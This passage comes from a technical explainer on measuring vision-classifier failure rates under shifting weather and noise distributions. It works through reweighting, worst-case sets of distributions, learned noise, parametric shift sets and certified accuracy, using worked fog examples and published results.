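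Effective sample size is calculated from the weights alone, without the test results. With the equal division, the largest weights go to tests in clear air, where System 1 almost always succeeds and the results vary little. With region A's division, they go to the few tests in dense fog, where the system fails about as often as it succeeds. Effective sample size is still a quick way to detect that a few tests carry most of the weight, but the tester should calculate the standard error from the results in each band before choosing between two sets of tests.

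### Conditions the test did not record

Reweighting corrects only for conditions the tester recorded. It assumes that System 1 fails as often at a given visibility in region B as it did in the test, which may not be true if the regions also differ in other ways.

Suppose all the tests between 50 and 200 m took place in daylight, where the system fails on 15% of images, and that it fails on 30% in the same fog at night. If half of region B's fog in that band occurs at night, the failure rate for the band is actually 22.5%. The overall failure rate is then 2.65% instead of 2.35%, and more daytime tests would not reveal the difference. Recording the time of day would at least have shown the tester that there were no night tests.

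Raindrop size raises the same problem in a region with finer rain, as do worn lane markings or unfamiliar road signs. Recording more conditions helps, but it divides the tests into smaller groups, some of which will be empty.

### Changing weather and vehicles that travel

The weights for a region are estimates, and they can be very rough for rare weather. If 100 years of records contain a single heavy snowfall, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run frequency runs from about once in 4,000 years to once in 18 years, even if the climate is stable. If the climate is changing, old records may also be out of date.

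If the densest fog became twice as common in region B, with the extra fog replacing clear air, System 1's failure rate would rise from 2.35% to 2.94%. A company that has already measured the failure rate in each band can update its estimate in a few minutes. It needs new tests only if the change brings weather that the old tests didn't cover.

Vehicles also cross regional borders. A truck that spends 60% of its driving time in region A and 40% in region B has a failure rate of

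0.6 × 1.09% + 0.4 × 2.35% = 1.59%

For a taxi fleet or a fixed truck route, the company can measure these shares. Private owners are harder to plan for, because the manufacturer doesn't decide where they drive. If 90% of owners drive only in region A and 10% only in region B, and all drive for the same amount of time, the average failure rate is 1.22%. The model would meet the 2% limit, although it would fail on 2.35% of images for the owners in region B.

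## When the distribution is unknown: the worst case over a set of distributions

A company entering a new city may have visibility records from the airport but none from the streets where its cars will drive. It can't confidently choose one distribution of fog, but it can rule many out. It could then report the highest failure rate under any of the remaining distributions. The real failure rate will be no higher than that if the real distribution is among them, so the company has to justify its set of distributions instead of a single one.

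### Robustness under one stated distribution

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct when random noise from a stated distribution disturbs the input. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave an early formal definition. It requires a network, a function s that is zero or more whenever the network fails, and an input model p, which is a probability distribution over inputs. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The probability of failure is

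I = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

where the bracket counts 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − I. Averaged over many images, it is the same as 1 − R(P), with the noise as the transformation parameter. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn it into a requirement by asking for a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small failure rate that the user accepts.

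When failures are too rare to find by plain random sampling, Webb and colleagues estimate their probability in stages. They draw 10,000 random inputs, keep the 10% closest to failing, and copy these until there are 10,000 again. They then move each copy at random, without letting it get further from failure than the cutoff for that 10%, and repeat the process. If the inputs reach failure after six rounds, the probability of failure is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

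They tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties to check. Other researchers had already proved that the network could violate 172 of them. Plain random sampling found no violation for eight of these, even with ten billion samples. The staged method found violations for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

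The method can measure rare failures with little computation, but the result still depends on the distribution p. Webb and colleagues take p as known and use uniform distributions in their experiments. They also warn that their measure may be unsuitable when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can use a failure that random noise would almost never produce.

### The lowest value over a set

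Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue that testers rarely know the noise distribution in practice. For an image x with true label y, they replace the single distribution ω with an admissible set A and take the lowest probability of a correct prediction h:

NPPR(x, y) = inf over ω in A of Pr(h(x + ε) = y), with ε drawn from ω

They call the result non-parametric because the tester doesn't have to assume one formula for the noise, such as a bell curve. Every distribution in the set must keep the noise within a limit. In their experiments, no pixel value may change by more than a given radius.

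The result lies between two more familiar measures:

worst-case robustness ≤ non-parametric robustness ≤ robustness under any fixed distribution in the set

The right-hand inequality holds because the minimum over a set can't be higher than the value for any of its members. The left-hand inequality holds for each image separately. If no permitted noise pattern causes an error, worst-case robustness is 1, and so is the probability of a correct prediction under every distribution. If some pattern does cause an error, worst-case robustness is 0, and no probability can be lower. Averaging over images preserves the inequality.

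An unrestricted set is of little use for the same reason. It includes distributions that put all their probability on one noise pattern. If any pattern is damaging for an image, one of these distributions always produces that pattern, so the minimum is 0 and the measure becomes ordinary worst-case testing. Requiring continuous distributions usually doesn't prevent this, because a narrow enough distribution fits inside even a tiny region of damaging patterns.

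The tester therefore has to limit how concentrated the noise can be. *Adversarial training* trains a network on inputs chosen to make it fail, and two papers on it add a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) applies the reward to noise and notes that without a spread-out distribution, the method reduces to training on single worst cases. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) applies it to the camera's position around an object, a natural change that is hard to imitate by altering a flat photograph.

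Capping the probability of each noise pattern gives a simpler limit on the failure rate. Suppose a network fails on 3% of patterns when all are equally likely, and no distribution in the set makes any pattern more than k times as likely as it is in that uniform case. The failure rate is then at most 3% × k for every distribution in the set. With k = 5 the limit is 15%, and once k exceeds about 33 the limit is above 100% and no longer useful.

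The worst case also depends on whether each image can have its own distribution. Suppose a classifier fails on one photograph only in light fog and on another only in dense fog. If each photograph can have its own distribution, the classifier always fails on both in the worst case. If they must share one, the average failure rate is 50% whatever the mix of light and dense fog. Wang and colleagues state the general rule in Proposition 3.5: letting the noise depend on the image can only lower the minimum. Weather doesn't depend on a classifier's weaknesses, so a shared distribution is usually the better model of fog, with separate ones for places such as valleys where fog is more frequent.

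### A learned noise distribution

Nobody can check every distribution in a large set, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures. These are weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre and spread. A small network sets the weights, centres and spreads, and the search adjusts this network to make the classifier fail more often, leaving the classifier unchanged. Each sample from the mixture is a short list of numbers, which the program enlarges into a smooth noise pattern for the whole image.

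The main experiment used CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and a radius of 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard set of attacks that looks for a separate damaging pattern for each image. All columns after the first give accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy without noise.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
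|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 90.8% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| WideResNet50 | 91.1% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% | 0.01% |

ResNet18 ranks first under uniform noise but third under the learned distribution, where ResNet50 ranks first. AutoAttack defeats all four networks on almost every image, so their scores under it are nearly equal. A measure between the average and the worst case can therefore distinguish networks that score about the same on a worst-case test.

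Part of the change in ranking comes from dividing by each network's original accuracy. ResNet18 has the lowest original accuracy, and its 97.2% under uniform noise corresponds to 85.3% of all images, the lowest of the four networks. WideResNet50 has the highest share of all images, at 87.7%. Under the learned distribution, ResNet50 ranks first on both measures, with 78.8% of all images.

ResNet50's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. The program that learns the noise uses image features from a classifier, normally the one under test. When Wang and colleagues used features from ResNet18 instead, ResNet50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1%. ResNet18 scored at least 76.3% with each of the four sources of features, so the gap between the two networks shrinks from about 10 points to 4.

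### Is the learned value conservative?

Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a conservative estimate, which is true of its definition but not necessarily of the computed value. Every distribution the search finds gives a score at or above the true minimum, so a search that stops early can make the network look more robust than it is.

Their own results support this. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, a mixture of three bell curves lowered ResNet18's score to 39% after 100 passes through the data, 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. The score was still falling when they stopped. The main experiments used 50 passes, though on far more images.

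Comparing what the noise could depend on gives a more direct check. The table shows ResNet18's score with a mixture of seven Gaussians, first with smooth noise and then with noise that the search sets directly for every pixel.

| The noise may depend on | Smooth noise | Noise set pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| the true label | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| the image | 84.2% | 69.0% |
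| both | 76.3% | 51.8% |

By Proposition 3.5, noise that may depend on the image should score no higher than noise that may not, because the first set of distributions includes the second. In the experiments, however, it scored 11 points higher. Noise that may depend on both the image and the label should likewise score no higher than 64.9%, so the main result of 76.3% is at least 11 points above the minimum it is meant to estimate. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values. The most likely explanation is that the more flexible searches are harder to complete.

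The second column of scores is lower still. Wang and colleagues left pixel-by-pixel noise out of the main experiments because the search was unstable, took a lot of computation, and would hardly work for large images. Those are sound practical reasons, but they aren't evidence that real noise is smooth. The smooth version generates 3,072 pixel values from at most 256 numbers, so it can't produce independent noise in every pixel, which is a common model of sensor noise. The proof that the learned score can't exceed the Gaussian score therefore doesn't cover this search, although the learned score was lower for all four networks.

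A tester can still use the method to find weaknesses. A score of 76.3% shows that some distribution within the budget lowers accuracy at least that far, which a test with uniform noise would have missed. The tester would also need a lower bound to claim that accuracy cannot fall further. A sensible precaution is to run several searches, including some with simpler versions of the method, and report the lowest score.

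Natural changes can also lower a classifier's score below its learned-noise score. The mildest level of motion blur lowered ResNet18's score to 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and to 33.8% on the harder Tiny ImageNet, where its learned-noise score was 53.2%. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because blur and dense fog can change a pixel by more than 16/255. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bell curves in a mixture could represent fog, blur or low light, but their search learns from the classifier's errors and uses no weather data.

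### Small, plausible shifts

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) build the set from changes a person can describe. They start with the distribution of the existing data and choose attributes whose frequencies might change, such as how often doctors order a blood test. They then shift each attribute's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount δ, where p is the attribute's probability. The set contains every combination of shifts whose size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most λ.

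For example, fog occurs 1.5% of the time in region A. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises the frequency to 4.0%, and a shift of 2 raises it to 10.1%. The tester can compare these figures with weather records, which isn't possible for a radius in pixel values.

Thams and colleagues also explain why the shifts need a limit, using the example of a program that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. With no limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Sets defined by a general distance between distributions can be too pessimistic for a similar reason. For example, the set of all distributions within a total variation distance of 0.01 of region A's includes one that moves 1% of total time from clear air to visibility below 50 m, which makes such fog 21 times as common as recorded.

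To find the worst shift, they approximate the loss, here the failure rate, near δ = 0:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

where g contains the slopes and H the curvatures. Both can be estimated from how failures vary with the attributes in the existing data, so the tester needs no images from the new region. Fast methods exist for maximising such an expression within a limit on δ. Searching the reweighted failure rate directly is slower and less reliable, because large weights make the estimates noisy.

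They tested the method on a classifier that labels computer-generated faces as male or female. Since a program generated the faces, they could produce new ones under any shift and check the predicted accuracy. With 31 possible shifts and λ = 2, the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average over 100 trials. Direct reweighting found a more damaging shift than the method did in only 4% of trials. It also predicted an accuracy of 82.1% under the shifts it chose, when the true figure was 88.9%. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23%.

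One of the typical shifts raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the rate of lipstick among young women from 92.4% to 86.8%. All 400 random shifts of the same size did less damage. A developer can use the typical shift to identify the associations the classifier relies on.

The approximation gets worse as the shift grows. System 1, the invented system from the earlier examples, fails on 1% of images in clear air and 6.9% in region A's fog. If the log-odds of fog rise by 1, its failure rate becomes 1.23%, and the approximation gives 1.22%. If they rise by 2, the rate becomes 1.60%, but the approximation gives 1.43%. A tester with only one attribute can calculate the exact value. The approximation is more useful with dozens of attributes, where checking every combination would take too long.

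Like reweighting, this method covers only the attributes recorded in the data, so it doesn't detect that fog looks different in the new city. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can create false confidence if the set leaves out important real changes.

### Certified accuracy under changed colour and brightness

A certificate is a proof that covers every distribution in the set, including the worst one, which a search can miss. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain one by having the system apply its own random transformation, such as a shift in colour, to each image before classifying it. If these shifts are much larger than the difference between two regions, the classifier receives nearly the same mix of colours in both.

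The proof pairs each original image with a shifted one. If the two differ by a transformation of size d, their randomised versions have overlapping distributions, and the classifier's accuracy on them differs by at most ψ(d), the total variation distance between those distributions. Suppose the average size of the shift over all pairs is ε. Because ψ rises more and more slowly, the average of ψ(d) can't exceed ψ(ε), and so

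|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ ψ(ε)

The colour transformation multiplies each channel by two raised to a parameter, so a shift of 1 in the red parameter doubles the red values before the program rescales the image. If the system's own random shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in each channel, an average shift of 1 can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. This limit depends on the average shift, so some images can change much more than others.

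Kumar and colleagues also found ways to make the loss zero. If the system rotates the hues of every image by a random angle, any earlier rotation makes no difference to what the classifier receives. This guaranteed 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, however large the hue shift. A similar method for colour shifts, which keeps one random colour channel and discards the others, guaranteed 87.1%. But the classifier can no longer use the colour information that these methods remove, which would be a problem for recognising traffic lights. The guarantees also apply only to the randomised system, not the original one.

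The proof assumes that two transformations in a row are equivalent to one with the sum of their parameters:

T(T(x, c₁), c₂) = T(x, c₁ + c₂)

Otherwise, the system's random transformation might not hide the regional one. Kumar and colleagues prove this for colour and hue, and for brightness and saturation when the parameters are positive. They leave weather to future work.

The distance-based fog formula also meets the condition. Adding fog with coefficient β₂ to fog with coefficient β₁ multiplies e^(−β₁ℓ) by e^(−β₂ℓ), so the coefficients add as long as the fog's colour stays the same. But blending two random pictures of frost into a photograph doesn't generally give the same result as blending in one stronger picture.

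Even so, a fog certificate would greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose System 1 adds random fog to every image, with β uniform between 0 and 0.06 per metre. If the region's average β rises by 0.003, accuracy can fall by at most 0.003/0.06, or 5 percentage points. But the added fog raises System 1's failure rate on clear photographs from 1% to about 12%, so the certificate only guarantees a failure rate below 17%. The car would also need the distance to everything in view before it could add the fog.

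The scenes also have to stay the same. If no transformation turns one image into the other, the method treats the distance between them as infinite. The certificate therefore covers the same streets in different colours, but not a city with different streets.

### Who sets the size of the set

The size of the set can affect the result as much as the system does. Using the distribution learned at a radius of 16/255, Wang and colleagues measured ResNet18 at four radii:

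| Radius | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% | 52.5% |

These radii don't come from measured sensor noise. A manufacturer that needed a score of 90% could report the result for a radius of 8/255 and truthfully call it a worst case over infinitely many distributions.

Results for one size may not carry over to another either. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist noise of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. During training, its robustness to noise of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to noise of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

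Thams and colleagues leave the size of the set to domain knowledge. For camera noise, that could mean repeated measurements with the camera at different temperatures and light levels. For weather, it could mean the spread between years and between stations, plus an allowance for the difference between conditions at a station and on the road. The manufacturer knows the camera best, but it also benefits from a small set. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by fixing the weather bounds for each region before anyone tests a system, ideally with the national weather service. The manufacturer would then have to justify any narrower bounds with its own records.

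### A set of distributions for fog

The following sketch uses invented bounds for region B, the foggy coast. Suppose its records and the differences between its stations support these ranges:

| Visibility | Lowest frequency | Highest frequency | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 m | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 200 to 1,000 m | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| 50 to 200 m | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| below 50 m | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

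The admissible set contains every distribution that respects these ranges and adds up to 100%. Finding the worst one takes no special software. The tester gives every band its lowest frequency, which uses up 89.5%, and then assigns the remaining 10.5% to the band with the highest failure rate until it is full, then to the next highest, and so on. For System 1, the result is

0.80 × 1% + 0.12 × 3% + 0.06 × 15% + 0.02 × 60% = 3.26%

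Filling the bands in the opposite order gives the best case, 1.73%. For System 2, the failure rate ranges from 1.60% to 3.78%. If the regulator allows 2%, the records don't establish that either system passes. A buyer who wants the lower worst case should choose System 1, but System 2 does slightly better under some distributions in the set.

The calculation also shows which data would be most useful to collect. If better records lowered the upper bound for visibility below 50 m from 2% to 1.2%, System 1's worst case would fall to 2.80%. Raising the lower bound for clear air from 80% to 84% would reduce it only to 3.18%. A few visibility sensors in the foggiest streets might therefore be more useful than many more years of airport records.

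The bounds all have to hold at the same time. If each of the four ranges has a 95% chance of containing the true frequency, the chance that all four do could be as low as 80%. Ranges with 98.75% confidence would increase that chance to at least 95%, but they would be wider, which would raise the worst case.

The set also needs to limit how the distribution can vary within each band. System 1's failure rate of 15% between 50 and 200 m is an average over one mix of fog densities. If the system fails on 40% of images at 50 m, and the set allows all the fog in that band to be that dense, the worst case rises from 3.26% to 4.76%. Narrower bands reduce this problem, but each one needs its own bounds and enough test images.

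Other conditions can enter the set in the same way. In the earlier example, a tester who knows only that fog occurs 4% of the time and low sun 20% of the time has to allow for any overlap between them. The failure rate then ranges from 1.56%, if they never coincide, to 2.88%, if all the fog comes with low sun. If the tester learned from hourly records that they coincide 2% to 3% of the time, the range would narrow to 2.22% to 2.55%.
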